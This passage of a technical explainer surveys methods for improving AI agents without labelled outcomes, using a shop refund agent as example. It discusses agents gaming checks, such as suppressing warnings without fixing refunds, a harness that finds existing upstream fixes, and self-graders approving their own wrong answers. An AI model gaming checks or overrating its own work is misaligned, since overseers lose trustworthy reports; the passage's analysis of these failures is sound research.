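| After 3 steps | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Nearly all the probability moves to the answer that was second most likely. If that answer is PayPal, the penalty has fixed the mistake. If it is another saved card and PayPal was third, the agent still refunds the wrong payment method, and PayPal is no more likely than before. The result depends on the model's existing probabilities because the penalty carries no information about which answer is right.

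### Why unlimited penalties can damage a model

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce log p(y) further. A safer penalty lowers p(y) itself, which can't go below zero. The change in the failed answer's logit is then −η × p(y) × (1 − p(y)). The two penalties push with very different strength once the failed answer has become rare:

| Probability of the failed token | Push when penalising log p | Push when penalising p |
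|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Neither penalty has much effect on tokens the model is almost certain about, which protects much of its grammar and tool-call format. But if the shop trains repeatedly on a fixed folder of old failures, the logarithmic penalty keeps pushing at nearly full strength against answers the model has almost stopped giving. These pointless updates can also damage the model's other outputs, because the same weights produce them.

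Penalizing a whole run also penalizes the steps that were fine, such as authenticating the kettle customer. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at one task, can largely cancel this effect, because successful attempts contain the same good steps and rewarding them makes those steps more likely again. Training only on failed runs leaves no successful attempts to offset the penalty.

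Clipping and GRPO's drift penalty also limit the damage from a bad update, but neither helps the model find the right answer. Clipping stops a sampled answer from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. The drift penalty discourages the model from moving away from an earlier copy of itself.

### Reinforcement learning from wrong answers alone

Penalizing wrong attempts without rewarding correct ones can work well when the model already has much of the knowledge the task requires. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model made eight attempts at each problem, and a program checked them. Training then made the wrong attempts less likely, with clipping to limit the size of each change, and ignored the correct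 ones.

The team measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of competition problems:

| Attempts used for training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
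| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Wrong, plus correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on wrong answers gave almost the whole benefit of GRPO on single attempts at MATH problems. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, while training only on correct ones narrowed it and lowered pass@256. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less informative because that test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem. Pass@1 matters most to the shop because it issues each refund once.

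The gradient helps explain why this worked. The untrained model could solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so the answers that gained probability were often right. When they were wrong, the model soon produced them in a new attempt, the checker rejected them, and training made them less likely too. Training on a fixed set of failures doesn't correct these new mistakes, because nobody checks the answers the model gives instead.

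Although the model learned only from failures, the verifier had to check every attempt, which meant 8,192 verdicts for each batch of 1,024 problems. If it wrongly marked a correct answer as a failure, training would make that answer less likely. With the imperfect detector in the earlier example, 43% of the penalties would discourage good behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone. Adding the correct attempts at one-tenth of the usual weight prevented the decline.

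Later work found that training on wrong answers alone does not help every model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three models. Training only on wrong answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than training on both kinds, and made a distilled DeepSeek model worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, penalizing wrong answers kept lowering the probability of likely tokens until the model sometimes produced garbled text. When trained only on correct answers, the same model learned to guess answers without reasoning.

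Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?*. They conclude that training on wrong answers works mainly where a model is already strong and fails on unfamiliar tasks, even though ordinary reinforcement learning can succeed there. For example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.5% of one set of logic puzzles before training and 42.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning with correct verdicts. A shop's refund rules are probably closer to an unfamiliar task, because the model can't know them from its earlier training.

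Wu and colleagues also trained models with random verdicts. Qwen's score on mathematics still rose from 41% to 58%, while correct verdicts raised it to 71%. On a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, random verdicts lowered its score from 45% to 33%, while correct verdicts raised it to 63%. So a higher score after training doesn't prove that the verdicts were correct.

### Pairing a failure with a success

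A penalty is much more useful when the model also gets something better to imitate. One way is to pair a failed run with a successful run of the same task. ETO, a 2024 method by Song, Yin and colleagues, first trains an agent to copy expert runs, then has the agent attempt the tasks. It pairs the agent's failed runs with the expert runs and trains the agent to prefer the expert runs.

ETO does this with direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a successful run s and a failed run f, DPO minimises

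L = −log σ(β × [log(π(s)/π₀(s)) − log(π(f)/π₀(f))])

Here π(s) is the probability that the current model gives to run s, π₀(s) is the probability from a fixed earlier copy, and β sets the strength of the preference. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO's training updates become small once the model strongly prefers the successful run, a limit that the logarithmic penalty lacks.

But the DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the gap between log π(s) and log π(f). Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers log π(s) by 1 and log π(f) by 3. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the successful run is now only 37% as likely as before.

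Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Co-Evolving Agents* by adding a small amount of ordinary training on the preferred runs. They also try to collect more informative failures. A run in which the agent buys the first curtain it finds is less informative than one in which it checks the size and price but gets a single detail wrong. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that such near misses are much better training material than random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write plausible wrong answers.

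Jung and colleagues likewise train a second agent, the "failure agent", to produce near misses. The environment gives every run a reward between 0 and 1, and the failure agent learns to prefer failures with higher rewards. The main agent learns from expert runs paired with failures by either agent, and from pairs of failures in which one has a higher reward. The two agents take turns training.

In simulated shopping, science experiments and database queries, the method raised Qwen3-4B's average reward from 59.5 with ETO to 66.3 out of 100, and Llama-2-7B's from 58.4 to 63.1 (the paper reports 64.1, but its four scores average to 63.1). Replacing the failure agent with a second success-oriented agent lowered Llama's shopping score from 66.7 to 62.8, so the near misses seem to help. On familiar science tasks, however, training Llama on expert runs plus its own successful attempts scored 71.6,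 compared with 69.7 for the new method.

These methods still need a lot of labels. The experiments used expert runs for about 1,500 tasks in each environment, some written by people and some with help from GPT-4. They also used a scorer that could give partial credit. The agent learns to copy any mistakes in the expert runs, and training favours the worse of two runs if the scorer ranks them the wrong way round.

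Pairs of failures add another risk, because the extra training teaches the agent to imitate the preferred run even when that run failed. For the shop, a run that refunds the right amount to the wrong card might score higher than one that refunds nothing, and the agent would then learn to send money to the wrong card.

### Relabelling a failure as a success at another task

A run that fails at one task may be a perfectly good example of another. If a customer asks for a supplier below a certain price, and the agent compares seven suppliers but finds none cheap enough, the run still shows how to compare suppliers. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, uses this idea, which comes from a 2017 robot-learning method called hindsight experience replay. It has four stages:

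1. A failure detector sorts the failed runs by type and severity. It discards those with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth saving.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent actually achieved, using the tool results in the trace.
3. A language model writes a new request that the run would satisfy. A different model checks that the run and the request match, and the first model gets up to three tries.
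4. A final program turns the new request and the unchanged run into training examples.

Ding collected runs from GPT-3.5 on WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites, and ToolBench, which tests them on online services. The WebArena training set had 500 successful runs and 3,000 failed ones, of which the method relabelled 2,144. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that it hadn't trained on:

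| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successful runs plus relabelled failures | 26.5% | 72.6% |

Across four models and both benchmarks, relabelling raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training only on successes. The paper writes these gains as percentages, but they are percentage points. The WebArena gain in the table, for example, is 8.7 points, a relative increase of 49%.

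The new requests account for only part of this gain. When Ding gave the failed runs random requests, Qwen still reached 20.4% on WebArena, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. Even training on failed runs with their original requests improved the untrained model. The model probably learns how to use the websites and tools from any reasonably competent run, whatever the request. Because the main experiments kept the successful runs, they don't show how well relabelled failures would work alone.

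AgentHER uses language models to judge what each failed run achieved, so it needs no expert to correct the runs. When a judgement is wrong, the resulting example teaches the agent that an unsuccessful run is the right way to handle a request. Human reviewers checked 137 of the accepted WebArena examples and found about four bad ones. Without the confidence filter, the share of bad examples rose to 15% and Qwen's score fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. A fallback rule also accepts some requests that the second model never checked.

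This check wouldn't catch relabelled runs that break the shop's policy. For example, a model could relabel the kettle run with the request "refund my kettle to my credit card". The run fulfils this request, but the policy still forbids the refund because the customer paid with PayPal. Changing the request doesn't make a forbidden action acceptable, so the shop should check every relabelled run against its policy. It could safely keep the part of the run that changes the default address, paired with a request to do exactly that.

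Relabelling the 3,000 WebArena runs cost only about $3, and the shop could try the examples in a prompt before training on them. Ding put eight relabelled examples similar to the current task into GPT-4o's prompt. It scored 28.4% on WebArena, compared with 29.9% after fine-tuning and 13.7% for the original model. Training added very little in this test, though the prompt also differed in other ways, so the examples may not account for all of the prompted model's gain.

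### Training on explanations of failures

A failed run also contains evidence about why it failed, and a model can learn from an explanation of that evidence. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, test this with a method called ROFT. An agent attempts a programming task and then writes four short explanations of the attempt. Each names an important decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson applies. Training then teaches the model to write these explanations, given the record of the attempt:

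L = −(1/T) × Σ log π(w(j) | record of the attempt, earlier words of the explanation)

Here w(j) is the j-th token of an explanation, and T is the total number of explanation tokens in the batch. The agent's actions are only context, so training doesn't directly make them more or less likely. The agent doesn't see the explanations on later tasks, so any benefit must come from its changed weights.

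In one failed run, an agent had to fix a naming conflict in a database library, where two things were called "session". It renamed one of them in the function that saves records but left the same conflict in a related function. The explanation described this omission and included advice to check other functions for the same conflict. Penalizing the whole run would also have made the correct half of the repair less likely.

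Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, before training. After 20 rounds of ROFT it solved 49.2%, compared with 48.0% after 40 rounds of GRPO. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the two methods could easily be chance, but ROFT took much less time. (On a harder benchmark, the paper gives ROFT's score as 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another, up from 23.9%.)

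Writing explanations may not account for the whole gain. Training the model to reproduce its own attempts, without selecting the successful ones, raised its score to 47.0%.

Light and colleagues tested whether ROFT works without information about which attempts succeeded. In the main experiment, the agent received the final test verdict before writing its explanations. A variant without this verdict also solved 49.2% of the tasks. This is the most encouraging result here for a team without labels, but it depends on two other sources of information.

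Programming agents often run their own tests, and the results stay in the trace. The shop's refund tool gives no such feedback, so the shop's traces contain much weaker evidence. The team also used labels to choose the training tasks, keeping 767 on which the untrained model had succeeded at least once and failed at least once in three graded attempts. A shop without a verifier couldn't select tasks this way.

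ROFT might also help when every attempt fails, which leaves GRPO no successes to compare with the failures. Light and colleagues trained separate models on single tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. The success rate reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. These results are weak evidence of learning, because a model that already had a 1.75% success rate would fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time. A more convincing result came from a task on which the original model had succeeded twice in 64 attempts, where the success rate rose to 12%.

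ROFT's offline version is closer to the shop's situation, because the shop has only a fixed log. That version trained on a fixed collection of attempts and explanations and solved 48.0% of the tasks. But the collection included successes, and the model was given verdicts when it wrote the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on a folder of failures would work.

The main risk is that the model learns from a false explanation. ROFT doesn't check whether explanations are correct, and their content affects behaviour. When Light and colleagues asked for explanations of how to solve tasks faster, the agent's later attempts became about 12% shorter. In the kettle case, a model without a verdict might explain that changing the default address was right, and training would then teach it to repeat the mistake. Because the explanations are readable, the shop can have staff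 check a sample against the traces and order records before training.

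## Choosing between versions without an answer key

A team that has written new instructions or trained new weights has to decide whether to deploy them. Without labels, it can't compare pass rates, so it needs another way to rank the versions.

Suppose the shop has three candidate prompts and a sandbox with copies of past orders. It could rank the prompts in several ways:

- Agreement: run each prompt several times on the same request, and prefer the one whose runs most often reach the same result.
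- Self-written checks: have a language model write tests for each request, such as "the refund goes to the account that paid", and count how many each prompt passes.
- Pairwise preference: show an LLM judge two runs of the same request and ask which is better.
- Execution signals: count rejected tool calls, crashes and other evidence that comes from the tools.

The shop could also skip the ranking, make one careful change and deploy it.

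All of these can go wrong. For example, a model that misunderstands the kettle customer's request for a new delivery address will probably write a test that checks her default address, and the agent's mistake will pass.

### Retrospective Harness Optimization

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, combine agreement, self-checking and pairwise preference. Their method, Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), improves a harness using a log of past runs, with no information about which runs succeeded. In their experiments, GPT-5.5 did every step, working inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex:

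1. Choose tasks. The model reads each past run, rates the task's difficulty and describes in general terms what makes it hard. RHO then picks ten tasks that are both difficult and different from each other.
2. Solve them again. The agent attempts each task three times with its current harness.
3. Compare the attempts. The model looks for mistakes within each attempt, which the paper calls self-validation, and for disagreements between the three, which it calls self-consistency. It writes a diagnosis and rates how serious the problem is.
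4. Propose edits. The model reads all ten diagnoses and edits a copy of the harness. It does this three times independently, which gives three candidates. Each can contain new instructions and new tools.
5. Select. Each candidate attempts the ten tasks once. The model compares each of these runs with one run by the original agent and scores the change from −10 to +10. RHO deploys the candidate with the highest average if that average is above zero. Otherwise it keeps the original harness.

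To choose tasks, RHO uses a determinantal point process, which favours sets of items that are individually important and unlike each other. For two tasks with scaled difficulties r(1) and r(2) and similarity s, the score of the pair is

r(1)² × r(2)² × (1 − s²)

Suppose the hardest conversation in the shop's log is a misdirected refund with a scaled difficulty of 1. Adding another misdirected refund, with difficulty 0.9 and similarity 0.9 to the first, gives a score of 0.15. Adding an easier address change, with difficulty 0.6 and similarity 0.2, gives 0.35, so RHO would pick the address change.

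Pan and colleagues tested one round of RHO on programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and assistant tasks in a simulated environment that changes while the agent works (GAIA-2). They compared it with ReasoningBank and two other methods that learn from unlabelled runs: Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a file of useful facts and procedures, and Sleep-time Compute, which condenses old traces into notes. These are the pass rates on tasks that played no part in the optimisation:

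| Method | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 59% | 71% | 29% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 62% | 73% | 30% |
| ReasoningBank | 61% | 73% | 28% |
| Sleep-time Compute | 64% | 73% | 32% |
| RHO | 78% | 76% | 37% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is large, but the gain on Terminal-Bench is only about three tasks out of 59. RHO may have done better than the other methods partly because it can write tools as well as notes. One tool it wrote for programming tasks finds compilers installed in unusual places and flags leftover files that would spoil a patch.

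Some of the programming gain could come from the agent finding existing fixes instead of working them out. The highest-scoring harness for SWE-Bench Pro tells the agent to look for a known fix in the project's history, including "upstream commits". The tasks come from real software projects, whose later history contains the original fix.

One round of RHO took 103 agent calls: 30 to solve the tasks again, 10 to diagnose, 3 to edit, 30 to run the candidates and 30 to compare runs. Pan and colleagues also tested Meta-Harness, which selects its edits using labelled tasks. It scored 62% on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 80% after ten. The one-round version used only 41 calls, although they describe its budget as matched to RHO's. The ten-round version used 320, and RHO scored within two points of it with about a third as many calls and no labels during optimisation.

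### How much the selection step helped

Pan and colleagues also tested the candidates that RHO didn't choose:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Average of three candidates | Chosen candidate | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 59% | 79% | 78% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 71% | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| GAIA-2 | 29% | 34% | 37% | 32% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, picking a candidate at random would have worked about as well as asking the model to choose. On the other two benchmarks, the model's choice scored two or three points above the average candidate. Pan and colleagues note that RHO never chose the worst candidate, but random choice would also avoid it on all three benchmarks about 30% of the time. So most of RHO's gain came from writing good edits, and these results are only weak evidence that the model can tell which edit is best.

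The earlier steps mattered much more. When the editing model received the raw traces without a diagnosis, SWE-Bench Pro performance was 60%, almost the same as the original agent's. Removing only the comparison between attempts gave 56%. The choice of tasks also had a large effect. Performance was 64% with ten random tasks, 62% with the hardest tasks and 58% with the most varied tasks.

The selection step makes only ten comparisons per candidate, each against a single run of the original agent, so one lucky or unlucky run can change the ranking. In pilot tests, the model also tended to favour whichever run it read second, so Pan and colleagues always put the candidate first. A team that copies this step could run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

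RHO needs no labels to improve the harness, but Pan and colleagues needed the benchmarks' graders to show that it had worked. A shop that ran RHO on its own log would get a new harness and a preference score, but it wouldn't know how many more customers the agent served correctly.

RHO also draws on all past runs, not only failures. The shop could start from failures alone, because RHO reruns the tasks and uses the old runs only to judge difficulty. But every comparison would then use a request that the agent once got wrong, so a new rule that makes the agent mishandle easy refunds could still win all ten comparisons. The shop would also need its sandbox, because RHO runs each chosen task six times.

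### Comparing each version with the one before

Lee and colleagues use pairwise preference in a simpler loop, Recursive Harness Self-Improvement (RHI). The harness is text added to the task prompt that assigns roles to several sub-agents and specifies what information they pass to each other. The agent builds a code repository, and an LLM judge compares it with the one built using the previous version of the harness. Another model then reads the history of these verdicts and rewrites the harness.

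RHI needs only one new run and one comparison per revision. It uses the verdict as feedback, not to choose which version to keep. In the published algorithm, the next revision starts from the latest version even if that version lost the comparison, and the loop stops when too few tasks show an improvement.

Lee and colleagues justify comparing neighbouring versions with a model of preference:

P(new version beats old) = σ(u(new) − u(old))

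where u is a version's quality and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = ½. If this holds, a version that wins more than half the time is better than its predecessor. However, u is quality according to the judge. If the judge likes long reports, u includes length, and a series of wins may only mean that the reports are getting longer.

The evaluation has the same weakness, because LLM judges also decided whether RHI worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a twice-revised harness beat the same model at its maximum reasoning effort on 20 of 30 invented research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. With Claude Opus 4.8, the revised harness beat a stronger built-in multi-agent mode at up to 60% lower cost. The judges came from two model families, which gives some protection against one model's quirks. But they read only the required reports, figures and metrics, not every file, and they applied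 the same criteria that had guided the revisions.

The model that rewrites the harness never sees those criteria, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts can steer the model towards them. RHI also tunes each harness on the same task used to test it. The results therefore show that RHI can produce work that LLM judges prefer. RHO's results are stronger evidence of real improvement because they come from new tasks and mostly from executable tests.

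### Using evidence from execution

Execution signals have the advantage that they come from outside the model. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTHE*, use them to adapt a harness to each new batch of unlabelled tasks. Test-time harness evolution, or TTHE, works as follows:

1. The current harness runs on every task in the batch.
2. Three coding agents read the traces, and each edits its own copy of the harness. One makes cautious repairs, one explores bolder changes and one takes an adversarial role.
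3. The edited harnesses run on the same batch, and the agents edit them again. The main version does this for three rounds.
4. A judge reads the final code, traces and signals, and picks one harness. The answers that this harness gave become the final answers for the batch, and it is the starting point for the next batch.

The judge gets up to three signals for each task. The first is whether the output runs and has the expected form, such as a single number for a counting question. For the second, a model reconstructs the question from the output, and TTHE compares the reconstruction with the real question. If the task comes with public tests, the third is how many of them the output passes.

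With DeepSeek V4 Flash in every role, TTHE improved results on all six benchmarks in the study. The success rate rose from 55.1% to 67.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 12.7% to 48.7% on BIRD, where the agent turns questions into database queries. Nie and colleagues built the BIRD set from 50 questions that the original agent had repeatedly missed, so the gain on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

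TTHE's judge often missed the best version. In one BIRD run, the versions it chose answered 25 of the 50 questions correctly. Picking the best final candidate for every batch would have raised this to 32, and also allowing candidates from earlier rounds would have added only three more, for a total of 35. Some of the chosen queries ran without errors but returned extra columns or the wrong level of detail.

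Nie and colleagues also work out when a repair triggered by a warning sign improves an agent. Suppose a check fires on a share m of runs, and a share π of those runs are real failures. The repair fixes a share r of the real failures and breaks a share u of the runs that were fine. If it leaves all other runs alone, the success rate changes by

Δ = m × [π × r − (1 − π) × u]

The shop might have a check that fires on 10% of runs and is right 57% of the time. If the repair fixes 40% of the flagged failures and breaks 20% of the flagged good runs, the success rate rises by 1.4 percentage points. If it breaks 60% of the flagged good runs, the success rate falls by 0.3 points.

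An agent can trigger fewer warnings without improving, even when every warning identifies a real failure. For example, a check might flag every refund the agent makes without an explicit "yes". A new version could always get the "yes" but still send the money to the wrong card, so the warnings would disappear while the number of correct refunds stayed the same. Nie and colleagues prove that if every warning identifies a real failure and a repair changes only the flagged runs, the true gain can be anywhere from zero to the share of runs whose warnings disappeared.

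TTHE is a better fit for the shop's search and reporting tasks than for refunds, because running ten versions of a database query does no harm if the query only reads data.

### Making changes without comparing versions

If a team can't reliably choose between versions, it may do better not to choose at all. Singh and colleagues, for example, have a coding agent rewrite the prompt once. They argue that search methods can overfit because they keep whichever prompt happens to do well on a small set of tasks.

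Their own results show that good labels for selection still help. On retail tasks, GEPA rose from 39.2% to 46.7% when it also had a separate validation set, compared with 40.0% for the single rewrite. On telecom tasks, a validation set raised SkillOpt, another prompt optimiser, from 25.8% to 44.2%, compared with 39.2% for the single rewrite. The evidence that overfitting is the problem is mixed, since GEPA did badly on telecom with or without the validation set.

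A single rewrite can also turn out badly by chance. The scores of three prompts that the coding agent wrote independently for telecom had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A team that deploys the first prompt it gets can't tell whether that prompt is a good one.

ACE, the playbook method from the Carnegie Mellon thesis, makes many small changes without comparing whole versions. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a Generator attempts a task, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator adds them to the playbook as separate items. Each item has counters for how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful, which gives a rough measure of each lesson's value.

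ACE can use correct answers, but on AppWorld it also worked without them. The original agent averaged 42.4%, and ACE raised accuracy by up to 17.1 percentage points using only feedback from execution. AppWorld suits learning without answers because its simulated apps return data and error messages that show whether many steps worked.

Other tasks give much less feedback. In FiNER, one of the financial benchmarks in the same study, a model has to tag parts of company filings with one of 139 labels. A wrong tag doesn't cause an error, so without correct answers the Reflector has to judge for itself whether the tag is right. The shop's refunds have the same problem when the tool accepts the wrong account.

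A bad update can also go unnoticed if nobody compares versions of the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Dynamic Cheatsheet had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and the agent was scoring 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. ACE reduces this risk by editing individual items instead of rewriting everything. A simple limit on how much text one update can delete would also have caught this rewrite.

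### Why agreement can reward a shared mistake

Repeated attempts agree when an agent is consistent, whether or not it is right. Suppose one version of the shop's agent refunds the correct account 60% of the time and wrongly refunds a saved card the rest of the time. Another version always refunds the saved card. Two attempts by the first version agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while two attempts by the second always agree, so ranking by agreement would choose the second version even though it is always wrong.

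Majority voting has the same problem, because it picks the agent's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Nie and colleagues ran the original agent ten times on each of the hard BIRD questions and took a vote. This raised accuracy only from 12% to 16%, because the agent mostly repeated its mistakes. TTHE, which changed the agent's procedure, reached 50% in the same comparison.

Asking several different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

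n(eff) = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. At this correlation, even a huge panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other data sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Cleverer ways of combining the votes barely helped, even when they used the correct answers. Some of these models are now old, and the task isn't agent evaluation. But Kohli also found only about two effective votes when the judges compared pairs of chatbot responses.

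*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges even when they all agreed. This matters when a team calculates how sure it is that a new version is better. If ten judges compare two prompts on 100 requests, the team has 1,000 votes but at most 100 independent comparisons.

Self-preference is an even greater risk, because the same model does the work and judges it. If the model treats changing the kettle customer's default address as correct, it will probably prefer the run that makes the change most smoothly.

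### Memory reward inflation

These mistakes can build up when an agent stores its own grades and uses them later. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save each attempt with a grade, then consult similar attempts when they get a new task. Without labels, the agent has to grade itself.

If r is the grade the agent gives an attempt and U is the true outcome, the grading error is b = r − U. A misdirected refund that the agent grades as a success has r = 1 and U = 0, so b = 1. Memory reward inflation happens when the agent grades wrong attempts too highly and then trusts them as examples.

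On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. Correctness was graded differently across models, so these figures can't be used to rank them, but the problem occurs in models from more than one company.

On BIRD, the self-grader approved 90% of correct queries and 76% of wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a query was correct. The agent stored approved queries in memory and used them as examples for later answers. Asadolahi and colleagues estimate that 28% of these memories would be wrong if stored mistakes had no effect on later answers. The actual share was 42%, because the agent copied from bad examples, approved the results and stored those too. A simple model of this feedback predicted 45%.

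Their correction, LUCID, lowers the grade of a stored attempt when there is evidence against it that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. For database queries, it looks for three things:

- The query fails, times out or gives different results when repeated.
- It returns nothing when the question expects an answer.
- It searches for a name or other specific value that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another task.

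About 90% of the attempts that LUCID flagged were wrong. Over the full BIRD development set of 1,534 questions, the agent averaged 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID outperformed self-graded memory by 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other. Self-graded memory still helped slightly, so inflated grades reduced the benefit of memory without eliminating it.

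### When a second grader is independent enough

The obvious remedy is to have another model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues show that a second grader must meet two conditions: its grades must follow the true outcome, and its errors must not repeat the first grader's errors. If V is the second grade, its error is ν = V − U. They split this error into two parts:

ν = β × b + η

Here β measures how strongly the second grader repeats the agent's errors, and η is the rest of its error. Moving the stored grades part of the way towards the second grader's can reduce the variance of the grading errors by at most

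(1 − β)² × Var(b)² / [(1 − β)² × Var(b) + Var(η)]

If η varies as much as b, a second grader can remove half of the variance when β = 0, 20% when β = 0.5, and none when β = 1. Under Asadolahi and colleagues' formula, a second grader therefore gives some benefit whenever 0 ≤ β < 1, so independence is a matter of degree, although they call it a necessary condition.

They tested several second graders on 300 of Claude Haiku's stored answers. Before correction, the stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth:

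| Second grader | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Stored grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, sampled again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A grader that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

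The larger GPT models were more accurate than the smallest one, but their errors were also more like Haiku's. Averaging them didn't help because they shared many of those errors. The grader that looked up evidence did far better than any of them. For factual questions, though, finding a relevant document can amount to finding the answer, so checking a shop's own records is unlikely to bring as large an improvement.

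The shop can test its judge on runs that staff have already reviewed. Suppose 40 of those runs were failures, and the agent claimed success in 20 of them. If the judge approves 12 of those 20 but only 2 of the other 20, it is making many of the same mistakes as the agent. If it approves about 7 in each group, it makes just as many mistakes, but they are much more independent of the agent's. This test needs labels, but a few dozen reviewed failures are enough to detect a gap that large.

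If the judge fails the test, giving it different information may help more than switching to a larger model. A second model that reads only the conversation sees the same confident closing message as the first, but one that also receives the order record and the payment provider's confirmation can see that the money for the kettle went to a credit card. For the address, the shop could show the judge where the parcel was delivered, or whether the customer wrote again to ask where it was.

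## Testing whether a change helped

Ranking candidate versions without labels can pick a winner, but it can't show how much better the winner is than the shop's current agent. Almost any change will look good if the shop tests it by rerunning the requests that went wrong and counting how many now succeed.

An agent can fail a request once and succeed the next time, even if nothing about the agent has changed. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran MemPro, a system for remembering past conversations, without changing it. About a third of its failures became correct answers. Suppose you rerun 100 failed requests with a new prompt and 35 succeed. If 33 would have succeeded with the old prompt too, the new one fixed only about two.

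The other reason is that old failures can't reveal new ones. A repair is a task that failed under the old version and passes under the new one, and a regression is a task that passed under the old version and now fails. On N tasks,

change in pass rate = (repairs − regressions) / N

The old version passed none of the tasks in a pool of failures, so the pool can show repairs but never regressions.

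Rerunning only the tasks that an agent failed can miss an edit that breaks tasks it used to solve. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests an optimiser that edits an agent's prompts, tools and control code, with and without the steps that check whether an edit also works on other tasks. On validation tasks that the original agent had failed, the two versions succeeded about equally often. But without the checks, the optimiser kept an edit that forced the agent to send its messages through a new tool, and the share of previously solved tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%.

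### How many tasks a test needs

Small improvements are hard to detect even with a representative set of tasks. Suppose the old version succeeds on 70% of requests and the new one on 75%. If the team tests the versions on separate random samples, the number of runs it needs for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Here n is about 1,250, so the team needs 2,500 graded runs.

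Running both versions on the same tasks is more efficient, because differences in difficulty between the samples no longer matter. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree count as evidence. Suppose the shop runs 100 tasks under both versions and finds 12 repairs and 5 regressions, a net gain of 7 points. If the change had no real effect, each of the 17 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

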